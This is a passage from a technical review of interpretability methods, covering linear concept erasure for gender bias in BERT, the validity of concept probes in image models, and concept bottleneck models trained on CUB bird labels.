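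For one half of the proof, suppose the average activations for men and women coincide. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activation, so it gives both groups the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. A constant guess that gives every biography that shared score therefore does at least as well as the classifier. For the other half, suppose the averages differ. Starting from the best constant guess, a classifier can then lower its logistic loss by putting a small weight on the difference in means.

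Suppose the eraser has the form r(h) = Ph + b, where P is a matrix. The covariance between r(h) and z is Pσ, so the eraser works if and only if Pσ = 0. This condition requires P to send the direction σ to zero but leaves P otherwise unconstrained. Of the erasers that satisfy it, LEACE is the one that minimizes the average squared change to the activations.

For a two-valued concept, let d(h) be the amount the eraser subtracts from the activation h, and let ẑ(h) be the least-squares prediction of gender from h, measured from its average.

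1. Subtracting d has to cancel σ, so the covariance between d and z must equal σ.
2. The part of z that ẑ misses has no covariance with any linear function of h. The covariance between d and ẑ must therefore equal σ too.
3. Among all quantities with a given covariance with ẑ, the one with the smallest variance is a multiple of ẑ. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.)

The result is

r(h) = h − σ ẑ(h) / var(ẑ)

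For a concept with two values, this is equivalent to rescaling, projecting and then undoing the rescaling, as described in the first section. The argument works for each entry separately and in any coordinate system, so the same eraser is optimal however the entries are weighted when measuring the change. An orthogonal projection along σ also satisfies Pσ = 0, but it removes the entire component of h along σ, which can include a lot of variation unrelated to gender.

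A concept with more values takes up more dimensions, but still few. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly predictable.

### How the guarantee costs information about profession

After LEACE, every linear score has the same average for men and women. If most surgeons are men, a score that exactly matches the profession has different averages for the two groups.

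Suppose the activation has only one entry, p, which is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and 90% of the biographies are of female nurses or male surgeons, in equal numbers. The average of p is 0.8 for women and −0.8 for men. The only linear way to make the two averages equal is to multiply p by zero, which completely removes gender but also removes the profession.

If we add a second entry g, which is +1 for women and −1 for men, we get the two-number example from the first section, with gender as the concept. The table compares LEACE's result, (p − 0.8g, 0), with two other edits.

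| Biography | Share | Before | LEACE | SPLINCE | Deleting g only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.56, 0.44) | (1, 0) |
| Male nurse | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (5, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Female surgeon | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−5, −4) | (−1, 0) |
| Male surgeon | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.56, −0.44) | (−1, 0) |

After LEACE, the sign of the first entry still gives the profession. But the typical cases, which make up 90% of the data, now lie so close to zero that a little noise can misclassify them. The two kinds of nurse had the same first entry before the edit, and their first entries now differ by 1.6, so LEACE can make a fair classifier unfair, as INLP did in the previous section.

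The edit did only modest damage on real biographies. *LEACE* ran the experiment on BERT's last layer with a linear profession classifier, and summarised the TPR gaps by their root mean square over the professions. After the edit, a logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance.

| | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
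| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The correlation between the gaps and the share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392 before refitting. But refitting the classifier (last row) brought back most of the gap while raising accuracy by 0.8 points. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which equalises averages only over all professions together. The TPR gap compares men and women within one profession, and a refitted classifier can use any differences that remain there. The result in the middle row is therefore probably due partly to a mismatch between the old classifier and the new activations, as well as to the removal of gender.

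### Preserving the covariance with profession

SPLINCE, the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, adds a second condition to LEACE's. Write τ for the covariances between the activation and the task label, here profession. The projection has to satisfy

Pσ = 0 and Pτ = τ

SPLINCE changes the activations less than any other projection that sends σ to zero and leaves τ unchanged. It exists only if σ and τ point in different directions, since no projection can do both to the same vector.

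The derivation above needs one change. The subtracted amount must now have no covariance with profession, so we replace ẑ by e, the part of the gender prediction that the linear prediction of profession cannot account for:

r(h) = h − σ e(h) / var(e)

In the two-number example, e = g − 0.8p, which has variance 0.36. The projection is oblique, so it moves an activation in a different direction from the one along which it measures how far to move it. LEACE is usually oblique as well. The edit leaves the covariances with profession unchanged at (1, 0.8), while LEACE reduces them to (0.36, 0).

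However, the SPLINCE column of the table contains the same information as the LEACE column, because both edits keep only the number p − 0.8g. LEACE puts it in the first entry, while SPLINCE divides it by 0.36 and spreads it over both entries. The female nurses are still much closer to zero than the male nurses. SPLINCE preserves a covariance, which is an average over the data, but that doesn't mean it preserves what the activation contained about each person's profession.

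The SPLINCE paper has a general result about this. If two projections have the same kernel (the set of vectors they send to zero) and one refits the final linear classifier without regularisation, both give the same loss. To see why, let θ be the classifier's weights. Its score on an edited activation is

θ · (Ph) = (Pᵀθ) · h

As θ runs over all possible weights, Pᵀθ runs over exactly the vectors perpendicular to the kernel of P. The classifier can therefore produce the same set of scores with any two projections that share a kernel. For a two-valued concept, LEACE, SPLINCE and the orthogonal projection along the difference in means all have the line through σ as their kernel. Choosing among them can't improve the last row of the LEACE results, apart from any effect of regularisation.

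The choice does matter when the classifier stays frozen, because its old weights are then applied to edited activations. It also matters for edits in the middle of a language model if the later layers are not retrained. It can matter, too, when training penalises large weights. In the example, a classifier that uses only the first entry needs a weight almost three times as large after LEACE as after SPLINCE to produce the same score.

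The LEACE experiments give an idea of how large this last effect can be. They erased part of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, which raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal eraser called SAL raised it to 3.24. At any one layer, fitted to the same activations, the two have the same kernel. (SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the average activation, so some of the difference may come from that.)

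*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports that SPLINCE was better than earlier erasers at removing gender from the biographies while keeping information about the profession. It reports the same advantage on WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. Given the result about kernels, this advantage can only arise when the classifier is frozen or regularised.

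### Estimating two subspaces together

An eraser needs a different kernel from LEACE's to keep more information about profession. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) fit two probes at the same time, one for the unwanted concept and one for the task, and require their directions to be perpendicular.

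The requirement discourages a probe from using the other label's features. If the gender probe tilts towards profession, the profession probe has to tilt away from gender by the same angle. The two-number example is symmetrical, so a small tilt improves one probe as much as it worsens the other, and the probes settle on g and p.

Real concepts may need several directions, so the method, called JSE, uses two nested loops. The inner loop repeatedly finds and sets aside task directions until none are left, and the outer loop then records a direction for the unwanted concept, removes it and starts again. A direction only counts as part of the unwanted concept if it passes two statistical tests:

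- It predicts the concept label better than always guessing the most common value.
- It predicts the concept label better than it predicts the task label.

INLP already used a version of the first test. The second one stops JSE from deleting a profession direction just because profession predicts gender.

Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on photographs and sentence pairs. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the task is to classify the bird, and the unwanted concept is the background. They trained on data in which 90% of the birds appeared on the matching background, land or water, and tested on data without this correlation. The accuracies below are for the four combinations of bird type and background.

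| Method | Bird and background match | They do not match |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% |
| INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% |
| JSE | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% |

LEACE did worst on the combinations that were most common in training, as in the biography example, where the female nurses and male surgeons end up closest to zero. Its worst-group performance was also lower than with no erasure. When there was no correlation in the training data, all the methods performed about equally well.

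Holstege and colleagues also ran a version of the test that Kumar and colleagues had asked for. They trained BERT on sentence pairs without "!!" at the end, then tried to erase "!!" using data in which it was correlated with the task. JSE was the only eraser that left the accuracy intact. But when they trained BERT on the correlated data, JSE did no better than LEACE. They suspect that training had made the two concepts overlap in the activations, so perpendicular directions no longer separated them. Gender and profession could easily overlap in the same way in a language model.

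JSE also lacks LEACE's guarantee. Deleting only g, as in the last column of the biography table, leaves p unchanged. Because p still predicts gender for 90% of people, the erasure fails by LEACE's standard.

### Gender information that should remain

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, argue that zero remaining information is the wrong target when concepts are correlated. In their example, an activation has one axis for the choice of verb and another for grammatical number (singular or plural), and the text uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Erasing the number axis is right, but the verb still reveals the number, so the remaining axis holds 0.88 bits of information about number, which is all there is to know. Getting to zero would mean erasing the verb too.

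They therefore measure the information in a different distribution. They split each activation into a concept component and the rest, and recombine the concept component from one text with the rest from another, as though the two were independent. Then they calculate which words the language model would produce next. If the rest still contains information about the concept in this distribution, the erasure is incomplete. They call this a counterfactual measure because many of the recombined activations would never occur in practice.

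A good concept subspace has to meet four criteria. The component of the representation in the subspace should contain all the information about the concept (encapsulation), and the rest of the representation should contain none of it (erasure). The concept component should also contain no other information about the next word (containment), and the rest should keep all of that other information (stability).

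Guerner and colleagues used the criteria to evaluate directions found by LEACE. For singular and plural in GPT-2, LEACE removed 78% of the information by the counterfactual measure and 69% by the ordinary one, and the rest of the representation kept essentially all the other information. The concept component alone held only 52% of the information about number. Across all the concepts and models they tested, erasure averaged 64% and encapsulation 50%. They could not tell whether LEACE had picked out correlated features or whether the models represented the concepts in a way that no linear subspace captures.

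In the two-number example, deleting only g scores best on the counterfactual measure. If we shuffle the g entries among the biographies, p no longer predicts gender, so the measure does not count p as gender information. But to use the measure, we have to know which component is gender, and that is the difficult part for biographies.

### Which part of the association to remove

Using LEACE means treating the whole linear association between gender and the activations as unwanted, including the part that exists because most surgeons are men. This makes sense if the purpose is to stop others from using a linear classifier to infer people's gender from the activations. Deleting only g, as JSE does in the example, treats the gender make-up of the professions as information the model may keep. A third option is to require equal recognition rates for men and women within each profession. The TPR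 gap measures the difference between these rates.

The third option seems closest to what people want when choosing a profession classifier, but it doesn't settle which words count as evidence of profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences that remained after they deleted pronouns: men and women may describe themselves differently, or they may specialise in different things within an occupation. The word "women" in a physician's biography could refer to a professional association she belongs to or to the patients he treats. In the second case, the word is ordinary evidence that the person is a physician, but it may also correlate with the physician's gender. The dataset has no labels for specialisms, so an eraser fitted to gender labels can't distinguish the two uses.

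The profession labels are not neutral either, since they record the title that appears on a web page. Suppose websites more often call men architects and women interior designers when they do the same work. SPLINCE would then preserve a covariance between the representations and the recorded label that partly reflects this naming habit. A researcher who distrusts part of the label would have to correct the label before applying SPLINCE.

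De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried swapping the pronouns in each biography and removing the first name. This changed the predicted occupation for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the classifier. They point out that the experiment shows what the classifier would predict if the same text used the other pronouns, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. In that case, anything correlated with gender might also differ, including the career the biography describes. "Gender" can mean the pronouns in the text or the gender of the person, and each biography has the same label for both.

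In my view, that last sentence is where the formulas run out.

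## Image concepts learned from their surroundings

Photographs make it easier to say what belongs to a concept. It is unclear whether the word "women" in a biography counts as evidence of a profession, but an annotator can outline a horse, and the pasture outside the outline is clearly not part of it. Researchers can then check whether a concept direction responds to the horse or to the pasture. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) did this for 148 kinds of object in *Probing the Probes* and found that a probe's accuracy on new images, the usual test, is a poor guide to whether it has learned the object or its surroundings.

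### Probes that never saw the concept

The experiment used ResNet50, a common image classifier, and activations from one of its last layers. The photographs came from Broden, a dataset that includes outlines of the objects in each picture. For each object, such as a car or a dog, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. They then built a second probe:

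1. Run the first probe on more pictures that do not contain the object.
2. Collect 50 pictures that it wrongly classifies as positive.
3. Train a new probe to separate these 50 from the first probe's original 50 negatives.

For a horse, the second probe's "positive" examples might be empty pastures. Both probes were then tested on recognising the real object in new pictures, half of which contained it. The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained without the object averaged 74%. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes' directions for the same object was 0.62. By comparison, the ordinary directions for sink and toilet, which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44, and the most similar pair of different objects, countertop and toilet, reached 0.535.

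The accuracy result is convincing evidence that high accuracy is not enough to show that a direction represents what its label says. A probe with no example of the concept reached 74%, which is 24 points above chance, while ordinary probes are 31 points above chance. Anyone who saw only the 74% might well conclude that the probe had found the concept, if somewhat imprecisely. Ordinary probes don't necessarily get 24 of their 31 points from the surroundings, though, since two probes can reach similar accuracy in different ways.

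The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence on that question than it seems, because the second probe's training pictures were selected using the first probe. The first probe classified all its own training pictures correctly, including the 50 negatives, and it classified the 50 false positives as positive by definition. Its direction therefore already separates the second probe's training set perfectly, so some similarity between the two directions is expected from the selection alone.

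The shared negatives add to this. If all the activations were pure noise, two differences in means computed from separate positives but the same 50 negatives would have a cosine of about 0.5 in a space with many dimensions, because half of the noise in each direction comes from the negatives. Real activations are not pure noise, so the effect here is probably smaller. Still, each object had its own set of negatives, so this effect probably raised the 0.44 for sink and toilet less. Fresh negatives for the second probe would have made the comparison fairer.

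The false positives for cars show the expected surroundings, roads and buildings, but those for dogs seem to share the features of living animals. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Being an animal is necessary for being a dog, so a probe that responds to animals has learned part of the concept.

Another of their experiments suggests that the ordinary directions do partly capture the concept. They moved activations along the "dog" direction and checked whether ResNet50's probability for each of its 1,000 classes went up. With every type of probe they tried, it went up about 70% of the time for dog breeds and about half the time for most other classes.

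### Checks on where a direction responds

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to use alongside accuracy. For one of these, hard accuracy, they keep the object and replace everything outside its outline with a random picture that does not contain that object. A probe that depends on background such as pasture should then fail. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83%, measured in a separate set of runs, to 55%, barely above chance. Some of this drop may be due to the composite pictures, which look unlike anything in the training data. Even probes trained to respond only inside the outline scored no more than 61%.

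The segmentation score measures how much of a probe's positive evidence comes from the object. At this layer, the activation is a grid with many channels, and each channel has one value z for each position in the picture. The probe's score can therefore be split up by position:

contribution of position p = b/P + Σ v(c, p) · z(c, p)

The sum runs over the channels c, v holds the probe's weights, b is its constant, and P is the number of positions. The contributions add up to the probe's full score. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the outline. Small objects get low scores even from a good probe, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing probes on the same pictures.

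Plotting the contributions as a map revealed an error that other visualisations had missed. Probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the probes responded to the corners rather than the whole sky because the network can detect the picture's edges from the way it pads them.

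The third measure is robustness to augmentation. They flip the picture, remove its colour, add noise or replace the background, and record the resulting change Δz in the activation. The measure is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

with v scaled to length 1. It equals 1 if the changes are perpendicular to the concept direction. All the probes scored above 0.9, but a random direction would do even better. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to any given change and would score above 0.99. A low R is a warning sign, but a high one means little by itself.

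The researchers compared several probe designs. A segmentation probe learns to predict the outline from the contributions at each position, and a mixed probe averages the segmentation probe's direction with an ordinary probe's. Any design can use pooling, which gives a channel the same weight at every position. Nicolson and colleagues had shown that concept directions can depend on where in the image the concept appears, and pooling prevents the weights from varying with position. In each table cell, the first number is without pooling and the second is with it.

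| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.16, 0.19 |
| Difference in means | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.14, 0.16 |
| Segmentation | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.61 | 0.23, 0.23 |
| Mixed | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.59 | 0.19, 0.21 |

Pooling helped almost everywhere. The mixed probe with pooling is the best compromise, since it is as accurate as the ordinary probe and does better on the other two measures. Segmentation probes rely less on the background, but they tend to learn textures, such as shiny metal for cars, and they need an outline for every training picture. They are no use for concepts without a location, such as "black-and-white photograph".

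More training pictures made the ordinary probes more accurate on both tests but did not improve the difference in means. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the average, but an ordinary probe can adjust its weights during training to classify that picture correctly.

### Beard and necktie

Outlines are less helpful when two concepts belong to the same object. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, including facial hair, neckties and whether the person is male. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues point out in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) that beards and neckties often appear together in pictures of men, so the directions computed for them are similar. The closer two directions are to parallel, the more editing one concept changes the other.

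Erogullari and colleagues tried this with an image generator. When they added the "necktie" direction, computed as a difference in means, the faces acquired neckties but also moustaches and eyeglasses. They then adjusted all the directions together to minimise

L = L(concept) + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term keeps each direction consistent with its labelled examples. C has one direction per row, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between them, and the second term penalises any pair that is not perpendicular. In the handful of sample images offered as evidence, the new necktie direction added a necktie and mostly left the rest of the face unchanged.

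A second test used planted correlations. The researchers stamped a date on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the rest. Removing the ordinary "timestamp" direction slightly raised accuracy on stamped pictures but clearly lowered it on clean ones. When they removed the perpendicular direction instead, the network did well on both.

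Small values of the weight α slightly improved how well the directions ranked pictures with the concept above pictures without it, but large values made the ranking much worse. With a very large α, the directions would be perpendicular but otherwise arbitrary. The effect also differs between concepts. In one run, the ranking got worse for "young" and improved for "pale skin".

Perpendicular directions can still be wrong. Suppose an activation has three entries, (beard, necktie, male), and the labelled examples give (1, 0, 1) for beard and (0, 1, 1) for necktie. Their cosine is 0.5. The closest perpendicular pair of length 1 is

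beard: (0.79, −0.21, 0.58)

necktie: (−0.21, 0.79, 0.58)

Adding a beard still makes the face more male, and now it also removes a little of the necktie. CelebA has a label for "male", so including that direction in the adjustment should reduce this problem. This would not be possible for a shared property without a label.

Regressing the activation on all the labels at once deals with co-occurrence more directly, because it estimates how the activation changes with one label while the others stay fixed. In this example, it would recover (1, 0, 0) for beard. *ConceptBasis* applies this regression to 256 visual concepts. The typical cosine between directions was 0.111, compared with 0.171 for differences in means. Co-occurrence among the labelled concepts does not explain the remaining overlap, but co-occurrence with unlabelled concepts may contribute.

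*ConceptBasis* also tested how well the directions combine, by adding up the directions for ten attributes of a picture and searching for that picture among 278 candidates. With the regression directions, the picture was among the top five matches 57.5% of the time. Making the directions exactly perpendicular afterwards raised this to 65.7%, and retraining a small network on top of the image model to separate the concepts raised it to 72.8%. The perpendicular directions did less well than retraining because the activations themselves still overlapped.

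### How much an edit damages

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, measured side effects on CelebA. They erased one attribute at a time by projection and checked how well a classifier could still tell whether the person was male, using only pictures that lacked the attribute. Erasing an absent attribute should change nothing, so they call any loss of accuracy collateral damage. With one image model, accuracy fell by an average of 15.3 percentage points when they erased the difference in means, and by 0.02 when they erased the direction from a maximum-margin probe. The two directions were much closer at detecting the attributes, with ranking scores of 0.83 and 0.88.

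The probe's edit may do very little damage because it removes very little. Unlike projecting out the difference in means, projecting out a probe's weights once usually leaves some linear information about the concept. Another test by Zaigrajew and colleagues supports this explanation. They put a watermark on photographs, which made a classifier less accurate, and then erased the watermark direction. In two such cases, the probe left 39% and 69% of the lost accuracy unrecovered, compared with 11% and 19% for the difference in means.

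Overlap between directions doesn't reliably predict how much damage erasing them will do, either. One of the other methods produced practically the same direction for every CelebA attribute, yet erasing it lowered performance by only 0.01 points, probably because the classifier made little use of that direction.

### Analysing the concepts jointly

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) uses beard and necktie to illustrate a problem with scoring concepts one at a time, where each concept gets credit for whatever the two share. The paper's method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts and the outcome the model predicts.

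The method first finds a weighted combination of labels and a weighted combination of activation entries that vary together as much as possible. It then subtracts what these account for and repeats the search. Within each combination, the label with the largest weight gets all the variance it shares with the others, and each remaining label, in descending order of weight, gets only the variance it adds. The shares of the concepts, the outcome and an unexplained remainder add up to 1. For a face classifier that relies on gender, the variance common to beards and neckties would probably go to "male", if that is one of the labels.

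Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin-cancer classifiers. They added the rim of a microscope lens to some pictures of melanoma and analysed a model trained on pictures without the rim. As they strengthened the correlation between rim and melanoma in the test pictures from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON's share for the rim stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's score for it rose to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts. In models trained on pictures with the rim, ICON's share rose with the strength of the planted correlation, up to 43% of the total at the output.

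Rane and colleagues also analysed a model that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, while linear probes also identified several health variables. When they retrained the model on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance.

Rane and colleagues assign the shared variance to the strongest label by convention, to reduce false alarms. The data do not determine which of two correlated labels the variance belongs to, so ICON can understate a weaker concept that the model uses. It also cannot identify a concept missing from the list. In the skin-cancer models, about 80% or more of the variance in the hidden layers remained unexplained, either because relevant concepts were missing or because the network did not represent them linearly. Rane and colleagues did not run ICON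 on CelebA, and they leave open whether steering along its directions would add a necktie without the moustache.

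## Correcting predicted bird features in a concept bottleneck model

The methods in the previous section search a trained network for a concept. The concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues instead learns its concepts during training, and a person can overwrite any it predicts incorrectly. Much of the research on these models uses the task of identifying bird species from photographs. Corrections in this task are harder to interpret than they seem, because the usual concept labels describe the species rather than the individual bird pictured.

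### Two stages and three ways to train them

Each training example is a triple (x, c, y), consisting of a photograph, its concept labels and its species. The first stage, g, predicts the concepts from the photograph, and the second stage, f, predicts the species from the concepts:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species.

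| Training | What the second stage learns from | Species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concept labels | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The predictions of a finished first stage | 24.3% |
| Joint | The predictions, while both stages train together | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises L(task) + λ L(concept), so the first stage can adjust its concept predictions to improve species classification, especially when λ is small. All three versions got about 3% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

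To test corrections, Koh and colleagues simulated the user with a program that looked up the concept label. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. With all ten corrected, independent training did best, as expected, because its second stage had learned from true values. One joint model, which was trained with λ = 0.01 and whose predicted concepts had drifted from their labels, got slightly worse when given the true values.

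Corrections also improved accuracy on the birds, but a large improvement took several corrections. The program corrected related concepts together, so the answer to one question about wing colour determined every wing-colour concept.

### How the bird labels were made

For each of CUB's 11,788 photographs, a single crowdworker marked which of 312 attributes the bird had. The workers were not bird experts, and their marks are noisy. Some described a belly as red where others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If the workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wing". They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. Later studies of concept bottleneck models mostly use these voted labels.

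Suppose there are 60 photographs of crows, and the workers marked "black wing" in 50 of them. In one of the other ten, the crow has white patches on its wings. In the rest, the wings are hidden or the worker chose a different colour. The vote gives all 60 the label "black wing". A first stage that uses the wings to reproduce the workers' answers will match the voted label in 50 of the 60 photographs, or 83%. One that identifies crows by their bills and outputs "black wing" for each will match it in all 60. Training rewards the second strategy, and any other sign of the species would work as well as the bill.

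A user looks at the crow with the white patches and corrects "black wing" to absent. Every crow in the second stage's training data was labeled "black wing", so this accurate correction makes the model less likely to predict "crow".

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case involving black terns in CUB. Most have black underparts, but a minority have white ones. The model tended to predict black underparts for the minority too, which led it to the right species. If it predicted white, it could get the species wrong. A correction helps with these birds only if the user changes the underparts colour to black, which is false for them.

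Hidden parts cause a related problem. Koh and colleagues followed the common practice of setting a concept to "absent" when the relevant part isn't visible, so a crow with hidden wings is marked as not having black wings. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have had no effect. The species error rose to more than seven times its original level.

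### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information about the task label beyond whether the concept is present. This can happen even when the concept prediction is correct.

Suppose a model gives "black wing" a score of 0.90 for blackbirds and 0.99 for crows. Both scores count as correct predictions, and the difference barely affects the concept loss. But the second stage can use this difference to tell the species apart, for example by predicting "crow" when the score is above 0.95. If a user confirms that a blackbird has black wings and sets the score to 1, the model's prediction changes to "crow".

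*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example of this in synthetic pictures of coloured objects. It compares two joint models, trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, which both predicted practically every concept and task label correctly. Replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values did not change the first model's accuracy, but it reduced the second model's from 100% to about 33%. The second model's concept predictions were already on the right side of 0.5, so the replacement only removed the finer differences between scores, which the model's second stage had relied on.

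They measure the leakage in a single concept as

max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the task label in bits, and I is the number of bits of information the concept gives about that label. In a dataset with equal numbers of crows and blackbirds, the true label "black wing" is the same for every bird and gives no information about the species, while the scores 0.90 and 0.99 identify it. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. A second measure applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts.

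Among models trained on CUB, the first measure had a correlation of 0.72 with the accuracy lost when all concepts were corrected. For a dataset of skin lesions, the correlation was 0.49. Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes: too small a λ, concept scores that can hold more information than a yes or no, a second stage too simple for the task, and an incomplete list of concepts. They illustrate the last cause with a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the listed features expresses, so training may store information about spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then overwrite that information.

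### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the workers' original marks for the same 112 concepts. The labels and marks agreed in about 82% of cases, and in 84% when only marks the worker was certain of were counted. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked a feature as present and the vote had removed it.

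A model that reported exactly what the worker saw would therefore score about 82% on the voted labels. Ordinary concept bottleneck models score 95% on them, but only 81% on the original marks. Some of this difference is legitimate, because the vote also removes workers' mistakes. But when a black wing is outside the frame, a model that predicts it has to infer it from something else.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained three types of classifier to predict the species from the original marks alone, without the photograph. The best got 37.5% right, compared with 0.5% for guessing. With the voted labels, the task is trivial because each species has its own combination of 112 values, and Parisini and colleagues got 100% that way. Models that see the photograph commonly exceed 70%, about twice the best result from the original marks. Saralajew and colleagues use 37.5% as a reference point and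 look for the source of the additional accuracy. They do not treat it as a ceiling, since the marks are noisy and a photograph shows gradations that a yes or no leaves out.

#### Information that bypasses the scores

One possible source is information that reaches the second stage without passing through the concept scores. The concept embedding model, a popular variant, allows this by design. For each concept, it computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", then mixes them in proportion to the concept's score. The second stage receives the mixture, which can contain much more information than the score the user sees.

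To measure how much the model relies on this, Saralajew and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on only the visible scores. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the new classifier's.

| Model | Concept labels | Own accuracy | From scores | From scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Voted | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Voted | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
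| Concept bottleneck | Original marks | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Original marks | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model's gap is 7 points with voted labels and 15 with the original marks. A linear classifier trained on its vectors recovered almost all of the missing accuracy, so the vectors contain the extra information. The ordinary model also has a small gap, although its second stage receives only the concept outputs. That gap probably comes from how the two classifiers were fitted, an explanation that Saralajew and colleagues also consider.

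With voted labels, most of the model's accuracy comes from the visible scores. Rounding these scores to yes or no barely changes the accuracy, because the pattern of yes and no answers already identifies the species.

#### Wing scores that depend on the head

Alternatively, the scores may contain information about the species that doesn't come from the named features. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of the picture each score could use. A linear classifier identified the species from the concept scores 72% of the time when each score could use the whole picture, which was 224 pixels wide. When each score had to come from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, accuracy fell to 43%. With patches 17 and 9 pixels wide, it fell to 32% and 16%.

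Some of the drop reflects a loss of useful evidence, since nine pixels are too few to show the shape of a wing. Concept accuracy also fell, from 96% to 90% with the largest patches and 76% with the smallest. Changing the network may have had other effects. Still, going from the whole picture to the largest patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points and concept accuracy by only 5, which suggests that much of the species information came from outside the relevant part. Training the patch model jointly on concepts and species brought species accuracy back up to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

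The patches also show where each score comes from. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the patch with the strongest response was near the body part in the concept's name.

| Part named in the concept | Trained on voted labels | Trained on original marks |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on voted labels, the model predicted wing, body and tail features mostly from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. This is the crow example in a real model, and limiting the model's view to small patches did not prevent it. Training on the original marks helped considerably with bodies and wings, but hardly at all with legs.

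#### Blurring the evidence

A model's score for "black wing" should fall if the wing is hidden. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part named in each concept and, for comparison, random areas of the image. In the patch model with voted labels, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.44 on average, 0.36 more than blurring a random area. Most of this effect came from the head. Blurring it lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.14.

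In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the concept's score by 0.03, only 0.02 more than blurring a random area. Blurring the named part still changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. The small drop in score may partly reflect the scale, because a probability close to 1 can stay there even when the evidence behind it weakens a lot. Whatever the cause, a user who sees the predicted species change can't tell why from the concept scores.

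Saralajew and colleagues tested whether a concept's score depends on what the user looks at, which is a precondition for correcting it, but they did not correct any concepts themselves. If the "black wing" score measures how much the head looks like a crow's, the second stage has learned to use it as a measure of the head, and a user who corrects it by inspecting the wing supplies a value for a different feature.

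### Corrections that improve accuracy

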